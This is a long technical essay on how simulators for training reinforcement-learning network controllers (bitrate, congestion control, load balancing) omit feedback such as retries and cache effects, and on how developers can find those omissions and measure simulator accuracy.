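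Their model server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. A small surge causes a brief delay, but a larger one leaves a backlog that keeps growing. They found that this failure can be prevented without adding servers if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server handles original requests before retries. They prefer the second method because longer waits add delay.

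To simulate retries, a developer needs to know how long clients wait, how often they retry, whether they back off and which requests the server handles first. A wrong guess can make the trained controller too cautious or not cautious enough. For example, if real clients back off but simulated ones don't, the controller will be too cautious and leave capacity unused.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. Metastable failures usually show up as high latency and little useful work, but a developer who monitors only those two measures in a simulator could miss an oscillation like this one.

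A simulator with fixed arrivals can mislead RL training by understating the harm of overload. Suppose a balancer can slightly reduce the average delay by running some servers very close to their limit, at the risk of an occasional ten-second overload. In the simulator, the overload causes less than a minute of poor service, which may be worth the lower average delay. In the real system, the service may stay down until an operator steps in. That is close to the simulation lemma's worst case, in which a system never leaves a bad state.

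### Viewers and caches

Viewers who give up offset some of the load that retries add. In the ten-second fault, the servers would eventually catch up if enough people closed the page for new requests to fall below 333 a second. A simulator that included retries but not departures would predict a permanent failure, even though the real service would recover after losing most of its audience.

Viewers who leave early also distort the results. Suppose 1,000 people start a one-hour video. For 100 of them it stalls 10% of the time, and for the rest 0.1%. If everyone watches to the end, the overall stall ratio is 1.1%. If those 100 leave after six minutes, it falls to 0.2%, even though the controller did the same thing. Facebook's simulator for ABRL ended each session when the real viewer had left, regardless of whether the new controller stalled more or less than the old one.

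A controller's choices change what caches hold, which affects how later requests are served. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000. Now suppose a new bitrate controller spreads viewers over more quality levels, so the cache must hold more versions of each video and answers only 85% of requests. The database then receives 450 requests a second, 50% more than it can handle. A simulator with a fixed 90% hit rate would not show this overload.

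The overload can then prevent the cache from recovering. In one common design, the application looks in the cache first and, if the data isn't there, fetches it from the database and adds it to the cache. If the database is so slow that requests time out, nothing new reaches the cache, so the next requests go to the database too. Restarting a single cache server can start this loop.

### Many balancers, one stale report

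Large services run many copies of a load balancer. Suppose ten balancers each receive 100 requests a second and share 20 servers, each of which can handle 60 a second. Each server reports its load once a second, and every balancer sends all its requests to the server with the lowest reported load. That server receives 1,000 requests in a second, which is almost 17 seconds of work, while the other 19 receive none. The next report shows the long queue, so all ten balancers switch to another server and overload that one.

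Sending each request to the server with the shortest queue works well in a simulator with one balancer and up-to-date queue lengths, because each choice shows up in the next observation. An RL policy trained in that simulator learns to follow this rule. If an operator then installs the policy on ten machines, all ten copies will pick the same server when they receive the same report.

A standard remedy is to pick two servers at random for each request and send the request to the one with the lower reported load. In the example, each server is in the random pair for 10% of requests, so the server with the lowest reported load receives at most about 100 requests in that second instead of 1,000, even though its report is just as old.

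### What Google's load reports missed

Google's experience with YouTube shows that load reports can mislead even when they are accurate. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the load balancer Prequal, which replaced one that tried to equalize processor use across servers. Each server program shares a machine with other programs and is guaranteed a share of the machine's processor, but it can use more when the processor has spare capacity.

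Processor use on YouTube's homepage service always stayed within the guaranteed limits when averaged over a minute, but it frequently exceeded them when measured every second, sometimes by a factor of two. A balancer that relies on one-minute averages cannot detect these bursts.

Equal use can also be the wrong goal. Wydrowski and colleagues describe 100 servers, each guaranteed 40% of a machine. On two of the machines, other programs use the remaining 60%. If a surge raises demand to 44% of each machine, 98 servers can borrow the extra 4% and two cannot. The system slows those two down, which may delay all their requests, or 2% of the total. Sending them slightly less work would avoid the problem, but the balancer can't identify them from its own service's load.

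Each Prequal load balancer probes randomly chosen servers to find out how many requests they are handling and how long recent requests took at a similar load. It rules out servers with unusually many requests in progress, then picks the one with the lowest latency from the rest. If all of them have too many, it picks the one with the fewest. Each balancer normally keeps up to 16 recent responses, discards old ones, and adds the new requests it sends to a server to that server's request count. Because each balancer holds responses from a different random set of servers, the balancers are unlikely to all send their requests to the same server.

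Wydrowski and colleagues compared the two balancers on 100 test servers in a normal Google data centre, alongside whatever other programs were running. When demand was 3% above the guaranteed share, the slowest 0.1% of requests reached the five-second time limit under the old balancer but barely slowed down under Prequal. At 74% above, more than a quarter of requests failed under the old balancer and none failed under Prequal. The old balancer equalized processor use better throughout.

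On a small part of the homepage's live traffic, switching to Prequal cut latency for the slowest requests by 40% to 50% and almost eliminated errors caused by imbalance. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, but the change was large and followed the switch immediately. Google had also used Prequal for two years, in more than 20 services.

Prequal also accounts for other ways in which load reports mislead. A faulty server that immediately returns errors has few requests in progress, so it looks idle and receives even more traffic. Prequal has safeguards against this. A server that already has the data for a request in its cache can answer it with less work than its load suggests. In part of YouTube, for example, such a server divides its reported load by ten, which makes it more likely to receive the request.

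Prequal is a hand-written controller, so its success isn't direct evidence about RL. But it shows that a simulator for training a load balancer might need to include other programs competing for the same machines, bursts shorter than the reporting interval, servers that fail quickly, and load reports that are slightly out of date. A simulator that gives the policy exact, current queue lengths on machines that run nothing else leaves out the conditions that made Prequal better than its predecessor.

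### What simulators for RL load balancers assume

Published simulators are often much simpler than that. In *Reinforced Workload Distribution Fairness*, Yao, Ding and Clausen (2021) trained a balancer that infers each server's speed from the number of unfinished tasks and how long they take. Unlike Park's balancer, it doesn't know the size of a task in advance, which is more realistic. Tasks arrive as a Poisson process, independently of how the servers are doing, and the paper describes no client timeouts or retries. In the first experiments, every task takes 100 milliseconds. Later ones use exponentially distributed times with a mean of 100 or 200 milliseconds.

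An exponential distribution varies more than identical tasks do, but it has few very long ones. The Pareto distribution used earlier for transfer sizes, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and the same mean of 200 milliseconds, gives a very different workload:

| | Tasks longer than 2 seconds | Their share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 0.05% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.2$ | 1 in 136 | 44% |

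With exponential tasks, a load balancer can almost ignore the possibility that one task will block a server for seconds. A policy trained on them is therefore barely trained to handle long tasks, which account for nearly half of the work in a Pareto workload.

With two servers and a load of 90%, the best version of the learned balancer left less unfinished work than the hand-written rules. With four or eight servers, it did worse than a rule that divides each server's queue by its number of processors. Yao and colleagues present this as a first step from the simplest assumptions towards more realistic ones, and they tested up to two balancers at once. The results help show whether RL can learn the task, but they can't show how the learned balancer would behave in a retry storm.

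More recent simulators have relaxed some of these assumptions. The one in *DLB*, for example, varies the arrival rate, but the rate still doesn't depend on the balancer. For that, the simulation would have to include clients that respond to delay, so that the number of requests is a result of each run instead of an input.

### Eight unequal servers

Even without such clients, a log from one balancer is hard to reuse for another. The log records how long each job took on the server that ran it, but a new balancer may send the job to a different server. *CausalSim* includes an experiment on this problem, using a method that learns from a randomized trial to separate hidden conditions from a controller's choices.

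Its developers created a synthetic system with eight servers whose speeds could differ by a factor of up to 25. A job that takes 20 seconds on the fastest possible server would take 500 on the slowest, so a simulator can't simply reuse a time recorded on one server for another. The simulators knew neither the server speeds nor the job sizes. The developers generated 5,000 runs of 1,000 jobs under 16 balancing rules, and tested the simulators on rules left out of training.

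| Median error | CausalSim | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Processing time | 24.4% | 124.3% |
| Latency, including the wait in the queue | 27.0% | 467.8% |

As with video, the supervised network could fit its training data perfectly without learning how servers differ. Each job ran on only one server, so the correct output was always the recorded time that the network had been given as input. Its latency errors were much larger than its processing-time errors, probably because an error in one job's processing time also changes the wait of every job behind it.

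CausalSim's estimates of the hidden job sizes had a correlation of 0.994 with the true sizes, but the synthetic system suited the method. Both simulators received the exact queueing rules, so they only had to predict processing times. Job sizes were also quite regular. Each run drew an average size and sampled jobs from a bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of at most half the average. The average had a 1 in 12,000 chance of changing at each job, so about 92% of the runs kept the same average throughout.

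Timeouts would be a harder test for CausalSim, which assumes that the balancer doesn't affect the hidden conditions. If slow replies cause retries, the balancer affects which jobs arrive. An appendix to the paper includes a preliminary RL experiment in which a video controller trained in CausalSim performed almost as well as one trained directly in a synthetic environment, but it doesn't include a similar test for load balancing.

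### A simulator that includes the feedback

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that does include this kind of feedback and compares it with real hardware. The paper studies servers that run language models for AI agents. An agent alternates between calling the model and using tools, and each call resends almost the whole conversation so far. In the paper's recorded coding sessions, the median call contained about 25,600 tokens (word fragments), and 98% of all tokens sent repeated the previous call. The server keeps its earlier computations in a cache, so it normally processes only the new part.

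They replayed the sessions on two real H100 graphics processors, starting 3.3 new sessions a minute. At that load, the processor that reads the prompts worked at a twelfth of its maximum rate. They then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. The extra sessions pushed older conversations out of the cache, so the server had to recompute them. This slowed every call and kept sessions active for longer, while new ones continued to arrive. The share of tokens found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and the median wait for the first new token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds.

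Arrivals returned to normal, but the server did not recover. Of the sessions that started in the following hour, 17 finished within the researchers' limits, compared with 138 without the surge. A 33% surge had caused no lasting damage. In another run, the researchers added a burst of short sessions. When they ended all of these sessions at once, normal service returned within two minutes. When they let the same sessions finish on their own, the delays persisted. This is strong evidence that the accumulated sessions sustained the failure.

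Their simulator starts each call only after the previous call and the recorded tool time have ended, so slow service makes sessions last longer, as on the real server. Replaying the calls at their recorded times would have broken this link. The simulator also made it possible to restart from exactly the same state after a surge and change only the later arrivals, which is very hard to do on hardware. In one configuration, the server always recovered when arrivals fell to 10% of the rate that would overload it without a surge, but never recovered when they fell only to 20%.

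Lu and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing its goodput with real measurements. Goodput is the number of sessions per hour that finish without excessive total delay or slow output. A session counted as slow if more than 5% of its output steps took longer than 50 milliseconds. For three scheduling policies on the H100 processors, simulated goodput was within 3% of measured goodput. But for BASIN, the policy they had developed, the simulator predicted slow output in only 0.5% of sessions, and the measured share was 13.6%.

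These two results are surprising together because goodput already excludes sessions with slow output. Either most of those sessions also exceeded the limit on total delay, or another error in the simulator cancelled this one out. A developer who checked only goodput would have badly underestimated how many users were getting jerky responses.

The simulator was less accurate on newer H200 processors, especially for runs that the researchers hadn't used to calibrate it. On the coding sessions already described, its predicted goodput for two held-out policies differed from the measurements by 2% to 12%. On a second workload with much longer conversations, its predictions for four policies were off by 5% to 11%, and it ranked those policies correctly. But it overestimated goodput for two others by 33% and 37%, and for a policy that combined several existing techniques it predicted 2.6 times the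 real goodput. All these simulations included the feedback loop, so modelling the loop was not enough to make the simulator's predictions reliable for a new policy on a new workload.

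## How can developers find the omissions that matter before release?

Even a simulator that models feedback can be badly wrong about how a new policy will perform. Developers can look for the omissions that would change their choice of controller, because adding every mechanism they can think of wouldn't prevent such errors and would make the simulator impractical to run. They can start with checks that need only the simulator's code and existing logs.

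### List what the simulator holds fixed

Every simulator calculates some quantities and takes others as given. *Plume* writes this division as two rules:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_s(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim P_z(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are again the state and the action, and $z_t$ is an outside input, such as the bandwidth or the size of the next job. The action appears in the first rule but not in the second, so the controller cannot affect $z$. Developers can check each constant in their code, and everything the code treats as part of $z$, to see whether a different action could have changed it.

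| Held fixed | How a controller could change it | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput of each download | Larger chunks often raise it | Different throughput under randomly assigned controllers |
| Arrival of requests | Slow replies cause retries and departures | Repeated requests, shorter visits after delays |
| Cache hit rate | Spreading viewers over more quality levels lowers it | Hit rate falling as viewers request more versions |
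| Competing traffic | Other senders slow down when the controller speeds up | Rarely visible in the operator's own logs |
| Computing time of the policy | A larger neural network takes longer | Time from observation to action on production machines |

A rough calculation can often show whether an effect is worth simulating. Suppose a simulator leaves out queueing at the servers, and a new bitrate controller gives them 10% more work. In the standard queueing model with random arrivals, servers that were 30% busy become 33% busy, and the average wait rises from 0.43 to 0.49 times the average service time, which is a negligible change. If the servers were 85% busy, the wait rises from 5.7 to 14.4 times the service time, and leaving out queueing is a serious omission.

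### Check whether errors depend on the action

Developers can use logs to check whether a suspected feedback exists. The cleanest check compares sessions that a service assigned at random to different controllers. If the controllers can't affect a quantity, its distribution should be the same in every group, apart from chance.

*CausalSim* applies this check to more than 230,000 Puffer streams. The recorded throughput clearly differed between buffer-based control and BOLA2, another hand-written controller. The networks were the same on average, so the controllers must have caused the difference.

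Developers can also simulate one controller on traces recorded with each of the others. If the traces didn't depend on the controller, all the predictions would agree. For BOLA1, which CausalSim's developers later retuned, ordinary replay predicted the stall rate well from traces recorded with BOLA2, which behaves similarly. Its predictions from the other three controllers' traces were far off.

How the error varies between pairs of controllers gives a further clue. CausalSim's developers measured how much the simulated controller's actions differed from those of the controller that recorded the trace. Replay predicted buffer levels well when the actions were similar, but its error grew sharply as they diverged. This pattern points to missing feedback. If the error were equally large for every pair, a wrong constant or a mistake in the buffer calculation would be a more likely cause.

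These checks are much weaker without random assignment. Bitrate controllers choose large chunks on fast networks, so a simulator that is worse at modelling fast networks would also have larger errors for large chunks. The checks also cover only the range of actions in the logs. If all the recorded controllers behave alike, their data will look free of feedback even when a more aggressive controller would cause a lot of it.

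### Add mechanisms one at a time

Developers can then add the suspected mechanisms to the simulator and see whether the ranking of controllers changes, because an omission that affects every controller's score equally is harmless.

Suppose a base station sends data to two devices, and each device's connection is equally likely to run at 10 or 30 Mbit/s at any moment, independently of the other. One scheduler gives the devices equal turns. The other always picks the device with the faster connection, but spends 5% of its time measuring the connections. At least one connection runs at 30 Mbit/s three quarters of the time, so the second scheduler would average 25 Mbit/s if measuring took no time.

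| Simulated connection | Equal turns | Faster device |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the average of 20 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s | 19 Mbit/s |
| Varying between 10 and 30 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s | 23.75 Mbit/s |

The simpler simulator predicts the average connection speed perfectly but ranks the schedulers in the wrong order.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, varied this kind of detail in a simulated 5G cell. An AI agent configured the cell, and the simulator had to predict what would have happened if the operator had given a different instruction. They tried four models of the radio channel and kept everything else the same:

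1. Signal strength depends only on distance.
2. Obstacles also weaken the signal, which adds slow variation.
3. The signal also fluctuates rapidly, as it does when reflections interfere with each other.
4. The scheduler also receives finely timed updates of these changes.

The errors in predicted throughput and delay fell at each level, mostly in the early steps, and then levelled off. Some error remained even at the fourth level, which had the same dynamics as the "real" network. More detail can't remove this error, because it comes from having to infer that network's random conditions from a recorded run.

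Farzaneh and colleagues used an ns-3 simulation as the "real" network and didn't compare rankings of controllers. Their design is still a useful template, but developers should add a step at each level: rescore the existing policies and train a new one. Rescoring shows whether a policy was exploiting the simpler model, and retraining shows whether the extra detail leads RL to a different policy.

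The order in which developers add mechanisms can affect the result, which is why the BBRv3 experiment couldn't isolate the effect of RACK. Developers can partly check for this by starting from the most detailed version and removing one mechanism at a time. If each removed mechanism stays out, adding and removing six mechanisms takes 12 versions of the simulator, because both sequences include the simplest and the most detailed versions. Testing every combination takes 64.

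*Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for traffic-light control (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), shows how to isolate a gap between simulators. Al Rafi and colleagues first adjusted two traffic simulators until a policy trained in one performed about equally well in the other. They then changed one thing at a time in the second simulator: what the controller observed, how its actions took effect, how vehicles moved or how the reward was defined. Delaying the actions reduced performance the most, but methods that predicted the traffic when the action would take effect recovered most of the loss, so the size of a gap was a poor guide to how hard it was to correct. They leave combinations of gaps to future work.

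### Keep full detail only where it matters

*SplitSim* (2025), by Li, Meiers and colleagues, describes a framework that saves computation by simulating only part of a system in detail. It connects separate simulators for computers, network cards and the network. A few chosen computers run a complete operating system and real applications on simulated hardware, while ns-3 simulates the rest with much simpler models.

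One test simulated 64 computers, half of them sending data to the other half. Simulating all of them in detail took 129 processor cores. Simulating half in detail took 65 cores and gave a throughput within about 1% of the full simulation. With a tenth in detail, the simulation took 13 cores and the error was about 10%. Using ns-3 alone, with no detailed computers, gave an error of 12%, so the first few detailed computers barely helped. The simplified computers add no delay of their own and fill the links too aggressively, and this unrealistic competition probably hurt the detailed computers' performance.

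Which parts of a simulation need detail depends on what is being measured. Simple clients are enough for measuring a server's maximum throughput if they send the right requests at the right rate. The clients that do the timing need detail too when measuring how long requests take. Li and colleagues chose which parts to simulate in detail by intuition and then, where possible, compared the result with a much shorter simulation in full detail. They describe choosing the right mixture of detailed and simple parts in advance as an open problem.

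Their largest example had 1,200 computers, seven of them simulated in detail, and took 175 minutes to simulate 20 seconds. A congestion controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 2,000 decisions in those 20 seconds, so simulating ten million decisions would take about 20 months. Simulations like this are too slow for training, but developers can use them to check a few finished controllers.

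### Vary the parameters

Even a mechanism that is in the simulator may have the wrong settings. Sensitivity analysis means changing a setting and measuring how much the results change. In the earlier queue example, where the link alternates between carrying 10 and 30 packets per step, the scores over two steps depend on how many packets the buffer holds:

| Buffer size | Sending 14 per step | Sending 20 per step |
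|---|---|---|
| 4 packets | 28 | 16 |
| 6 packets | 28 | 24 |
| 7 packets | 28 | 28 |
| 8 packets | 28 | 32 |
| 10 packets or more | 28 | 40 |

The ranking of these two controllers changes at a buffer size of seven packets, so a developer choosing between them only needs to know whether the buffer is larger or smaller than that. Training a new controller requires a more precise measurement, because the best sending rate rises by one for every extra packet of buffer, up to a rate of 20.

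Changing one setting at a time can miss such effects, as Floyd and Paxson warned. If the developer had assumed that the link always carries at least 20 packets, neither controller would ever fill the buffer, and the buffer's size would seem irrelevant. Varying settings two at a time catches this case. With ten settings and five values each, there are 1,125 pairs of values to test, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten settings.

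### Train over many conditions

When developers don't know the real settings, they can train the policy on a range of them. In domain randomization, the simulator draws new values for settings such as capacity, delay and queue size on each run, so the policy can't rely on any one combination.

But policies are harder to train on a wide range of conditions. In *Optimizing Learned Networking Rate Adaptation via Guided Reward Reweighting*, Xia (2024) trained policies for video, congestion control and load balancing on increasingly wide ranges. The policies' average lead over hand-written rules shrank as the ranges grew, and they did worse than the rules in a substantial share of the test conditions. Xia suggests this is because each update uses only 20 to 50 randomly chosen environments, so successive updates can push the policy in different directions.

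Genet, the training method in Xia's dissertation, looks for conditions where the policy trails a hand-written rule. For simulator settings $p$, it calculates

$$\text{Gap}(p) = R(\pi_{\text{rule}}, p) - R(\pi_{\text{RL}}, p),$$

where $R$ is the average reward over ten simulated environments with those settings. A large gap means that a better way of handling these conditions exists and is simple enough for an engineer to write down, so the policy can probably learn it. Comparing the policy with a perfect controller is less informative, because some conditions are hard for any realistic controller. In congestion control, the gap to the rule had a correlation of 0.88 with how much the policy improved after training on those conditions. For the gap to the perfect controller, the correlation was 0.49.

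Genet trains the policy briefly, then tries 15 sets of conditions to find one with a large gap. It chooses them by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to estimate where the gap might be largest. It then draws 30% of the training environments from the new conditions and the rest from the previous mixture. Training stops after nine such changes.

On new simulated conditions drawn from the same ranges, Genet's policies scored 8% to 25% higher than ordinary RL for video, 14% to 24% higher for congestion control and 15% higher for load balancing. Xia also tested the video and congestion control policies on five real network paths, where they beat the alternatives in all but two cases. In one, the connection was always fast enough for the highest video quality, so no controller could do better. In the other, the path had a deeper queue than any in training, and Genet's congestion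 controller did worse than its competitors. Genet had varied queue size in training, but the range was too narrow.

The choice of rule also limits what Genet can find. If the rule is Cubic, which treats every loss as congestion, the policy will seldom trail it under random losses, so Genet will rarely select those conditions even though the policy might have much to learn from them. More importantly for finding omissions, the rule and the policy run in the same simulator, so the gap between them reveals weaknesses in the policy but not mechanisms missing from the simulator.

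### Show the policy more of the rare traces

Developers who train on recorded traces have a similar problem, because most recordings come from easy conditions. In the Puffer data behind the RL controllers Maguro and Unagi, fewer than 6.5% of traces had an average throughput below the average bitrate of the highest-quality video. *Plume* describes how Maguro's developers gave rare traces more weight:

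- They calculated a large set of statistics for each trace and repeatedly discarded those that did least to distinguish one group of traces from another.
- They used the remaining statistics to sort the traces into groups, with the number of groups chosen automatically.
- They gave each trace a weight of $1/f$, where $f$ is its group's share of all traces, so that training drew on every group equally often.

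If 6.5% of the traces were slow and formed one of two equally weighted groups, half of the training would use slow traces, almost eight times their original share. In simulation, a simple two-group version improved results on slow traces without making overall results worse. A common alternative, which replays the policy's most surprising past experiences more often, made no significant difference. It can't make up for the policy having had little training on slow connections.

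Comparing Maguro with Unagi, the version trained on randomly chosen traces, isolates the effect of trace selection unusually well. Over a year on Puffer, Unagi stalled 45% less than a controller tuned with CausalSim, and Maguro stalled 75% less. Maguro therefore stalled about 55% less than Unagi, with almost the same picture quality. Some of the difference could be luck, since each was the best of only four training runs.

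The advantage didn't carry over to the paid viewers of ABR-Arena, where Maguro stalled slightly more than Unagi. Reweighting can make rare recordings count for more without adding any unrecorded conditions.

### Search for failures

Random sampling may never produce the worst conditions for a particular controller. An adversarial search looks for them by changing the simulated network to make the controller perform badly. The search needs a sensible target, because otherwise it can simply cut the link's capacity to zero. Xia tested a method that generates bandwidth traces to maximize the difference between the controller's score and the best possible score, with a penalty for erratic bandwidth. A policy trained on such traces scored lower than Genet's in Xia's simulated tests, but that comparison tested the traces for training rather than for finding faults.

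Fuzzing applies the same idea to software as it runs. A fuzzer for congestion control starts with an ordinary schedule of packet losses, competing traffic and capacity changes. It makes small random edits to the schedule, runs the controller on each new version and keeps the schedules with the worst results as starting points for the next round. Because the controller can be the production program, fuzzing can find coding errors as well as bad decisions.

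Suppose a fault appears only if three particular packets are lost. If each packet has a 1% chance of being lost, random testing will trigger the fault about once in a million runs. A fuzzer can find it much sooner if each of those losses makes the result slightly worse, because it can keep the first loss while looking for the second.

A failure found this way proves that the controller fails under those conditions in that test environment. Developers still have to judge whether the conditions could occur on a real network, and whether that network would respond the same way. A search that finds nothing proves very little, since it has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible conditions.

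Formal verification can cover every case within stated limits. The developer writes down a property that the policy should have, and a program either proves it or finds a counterexample. Suppose a very small policy changes the sending rate by a fraction

$$\Delta = 0.3 - 0.5\max(0, d - 0.2) - 0.4\,\ell,$$

where $d$ is the queueing delay divided by the path's minimum round-trip time and $\ell$ is the share of packets lost. The developer wants the sender to slow down whenever $d$ is at least 1. At $d = 1$ with no losses, $\Delta = -0.1$, and more delay or loss can only lower it. The property therefore holds for infinitely many inputs, without a single simulation. Real neural networks contain many such $\max$ terms. Each can be active or inactive, so the number of cases to check can double with every term, and proofs quickly become expensive.

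The proof is correct, but it applies only to the cases the property covers. It doesn't cover what happens when a link has a very small buffer and drops packets before the delay can build up. With $d = 0.1$ and half of all packets lost, this policy increases its rate by 10%.

Proving a property about results over time, such as "the sender eventually uses at least half of the link", also requires a mathematical model of the network. The proof holds for every network that fits the model. If the model assumes that packets always arrive in order, the proof doesn't cover a network that reorders them.

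### What if nobody thought of the missing mechanism?

All of these methods vary only what a developer has already represented, whether as a parameter, an optional mechanism or a term in a proof, and more variation doesn't overcome this limit. *Simulating Network Paths with Recurrent Buffering Units* (Anshumaan, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Path simulators often represent a connection as one queue that sends packets in the order they arrive. Suppose a packet has to wait 20 milliseconds in the queue, and the sender transmits another one 5 milliseconds later. The second packet has to wait behind the first for at least the remaining 15 milliseconds, so it can't overtake it.

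Anshumaan and colleagues proved that their learned version of this queue never delivers packets out of order, whatever its parameters. Real networks sometimes do, and to reproduce this the team had to add parallel queues so that packets could take different routes. A developer who randomized every setting of a single queue would still never expose the policy to reordering during training.

Real data can reveal an omission that nobody had guessed. Developers can search their logs for events that the simulator cannot produce under any settings, such as packets arriving out of order or duplicate requests. One confirmed event proves that the simulator leaves something out, but not that the omission matters. Developers can also look for patterns in the simulator's prediction errors. If the errors are concentrated on one mobile operator, at one time of day or just after pauses in sending, the simulator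 probably leaves out something related to that condition.

Developers can also find omissions by examining existing controllers. When Xia added hand-written rules to RL simulators, some of the simulators had enough features for the RL policy but not for the rules. Special cases in production code record past problems. For example, someone designing a simulator might not think of faulty servers that look idle, but would learn about them by reading the code of Google's load balancer Prequal.

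Developers can test the simulator more directly by trying to reproduce past incidents in it, each with the controller that was running at the time. If they can't reproduce one, the simulator lacks something that has already caused harm. To estimate how much else is missing, they could build the simulator using only the older incidents and then try to reproduce the newer ones. If it reproduced seven out of ten, it would miss an estimated 30% of similar incidents, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

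Incident records are also incomplete, because companies publish reports mainly about large outages. A mechanism that reduces every user's throughput by 2% may never cause an incident. Prediction errors are better at revealing small, persistent effects like this, provided the logs measure the affected quantity.

Neither source reveals omissions that matter only under the new controller, such as the missing buffer limit in the queue example. Developers can still compare the new controller's simulated behaviour with the logs and mark as untested every combination of conditions and actions that has no close match there.

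## How can developers measure whether a simulator is good enough?

Developers who know what their simulator leaves out must still measure how large its errors are and judge whether errors of that size would change their decision, so the right test depends on what the simulator is for. A 10% error hardly matters if a new controller is expected to halve stalls, but it makes the simulator useless for detecting a 1% gain.

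### Three uses of a simulator

In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang (2025) recalls a discussion about optimizing a wireless network with RL, in which Jiang suggested building a simulator first. A collaborator objected that modelling how the radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of a "digital twin", a near-replica of the network in which they would train the policy they later deployed, whereas Jiang wanted a simple "vibe simulator" for testing the pipeline, including data collection, the learning algorithm and evaluation. They would discard the policy trained in the vibe simulator and train the policy for deployment on data from the real network.

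A near-replica has to respond correctly to whatever the policy does, including actions that no earlier controller took, and the evidence that it does so has to come from the real system. A rough simulator can get the numbers wrong, but it must impose the same restrictions as the real project. If developers will have only logs from one cautious controller, their algorithm must also learn from such logs in the simulator, without experimenting freely. They can then check whether it finds a policy that they know to be good in the simulator. Jiang says that success there doesn't guarantee success on the real system, but failure can rule out hopeless approaches.

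Developers also use simulators to choose among finished controllers. CausalSim's developers, for example, evaluated more than 150 versions of two bitrate controllers in two days, then tried one version on real viewers. A simulator used this way has to rank the candidates correctly but doesn't have to forecast their stall ratios.

### Distance between distributions

Developers can rarely compare a simulated session with its real counterpart, because each real session ran under only one controller. Comparing individual packets is also awkward, because a simulator may predict a delay for a packet that the real network lost, as Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues point out in their survey of network models, *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (2026). Developers therefore often compare distributions, such as those of simulated and real delays.

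A common measure is the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. If $F(x)$ is the share of real values that are at most $x$, and $\hat F(x)$ is the same share in the simulator, the distance is

$$\text{EMD} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big|F(x) - \hat F(x)\big|\, dx .$$

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the simulated values would have to move to match the real distribution. Suppose 99% of real requests take 50 milliseconds and 1% take 1,000. If a simulator predicts 50 milliseconds for every request, 1% of its values have to move by 950 milliseconds, so the distance is 9.5 milliseconds. A simulator that makes every request 9.5 milliseconds too slow has the same distance. But a load balancer trained without the slow requests could perform badly, while a constant extra delay may be harmless.

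The earth mover's distance also ignores the order of events. One link might switch between 2 and 8 Mbit/s every second, while another runs at 2 Mbit/s for five minutes and then at 8 for five minutes. Their throughput distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero. A player with ten seconds of video buffered could stream at 5 Mbit/s over the first link without stalling, but over the second it would stall after about 17 seconds.

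Güemes-Palau and colleagues add that nobody has a clear way to tell whether a given distance is good or bad, only that smaller is better. *Data-Driven Network Path Simulation with iBox*, for example, scales the distance to run from 0 to 1 and describes most of its results as close to 0. For throughput on a wired path in Colombia, however, the distance was 0.35 for Cubic, the congestion controller used to fit the simulator, and 0.19 for Vegas, which was not used to fit it. A developer can't tell from either distance whether the controller that does better in the simulator would also do better on the real path.

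### Held-out controllers and rankings

A held-out controller test comes closer to the developer's problem. The developer builds the simulator from data on some controllers, uses it to predict how another will perform, and compares the prediction with that controller's measured results. In such tests on Puffer, *CausalSim* mispredicted stall rates by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay.

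This test is easy to pass if the held-out controller behaves like the others. Plain supervised learning even did slightly better than CausalSim in about 30% of the buffer-level comparisons, and in all of those the controllers made similar choices. Developers should therefore report how much the held-out controller's actions differed from those in the data used to build the simulator. They also need a new held-out controller for the final test if they adjusted the simulator after seeing earlier results.

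Developers who use a simulator to choose among controllers can count how many pairs it ranks in the right order. CausalSim got one close pair wrong, BOLA1 and BOLA2, whose measured stall rates differed by about 13%. But the count treats every pair as equally important. Suppose five controllers have true scores of 80, 60, 59, 58 and 57. A simulator that swaps the top two and one that swaps the bottom two both get nine of the ten pairs right. A developer who picks the simulated winner loses 20 points with the first simulator and nothing with the second. This loss is therefore worth reporting alongside the count.

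### Tails and subgroups

A simulator can predict the average accurately and still be badly wrong about the worst cases, as with the simulator of AI agent servers that predicted slow output in 0.5% of sessions when the measured share was 13.6%. Developers can compare simulated and measured high percentiles directly, but they need a lot of data. In a test with 10,000 requests, the slowest 0.1% is only ten requests, and a single burst of traffic may have caused all ten.

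Errors in different groups of users can also cancel out. In this example, 90% of viewing time is on fast connections and 10% is on slow ones:

| | Real stall ratio | Simulated stall ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fast connections | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Slow connections | 1.00% | 0.55% |
| Everyone | 0.235% | 0.235% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the simulator misses almost half of the stalls on slow connections. A policy trained in it would probably take too many risks on those connections.

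Developers should group sessions by something the controller cannot change. The CausalSim paper grouped them by minimum round-trip time, which on Puffer doesn't depend on the bitrate controller, and found that its results held within the groups. Grouping by recorded throughput would be less reliable, because a controller that fetches larger chunks can move the same viewer into a faster group.

All these measures need real data, which few researchers have. Only a few groups and companies can record real traffic, and publishing it can compromise users' privacy. Güemes-Palau and colleagues found that more than half of the models they surveyed were tested mainly against simulated data.

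### Pantheon's calibrated emulators

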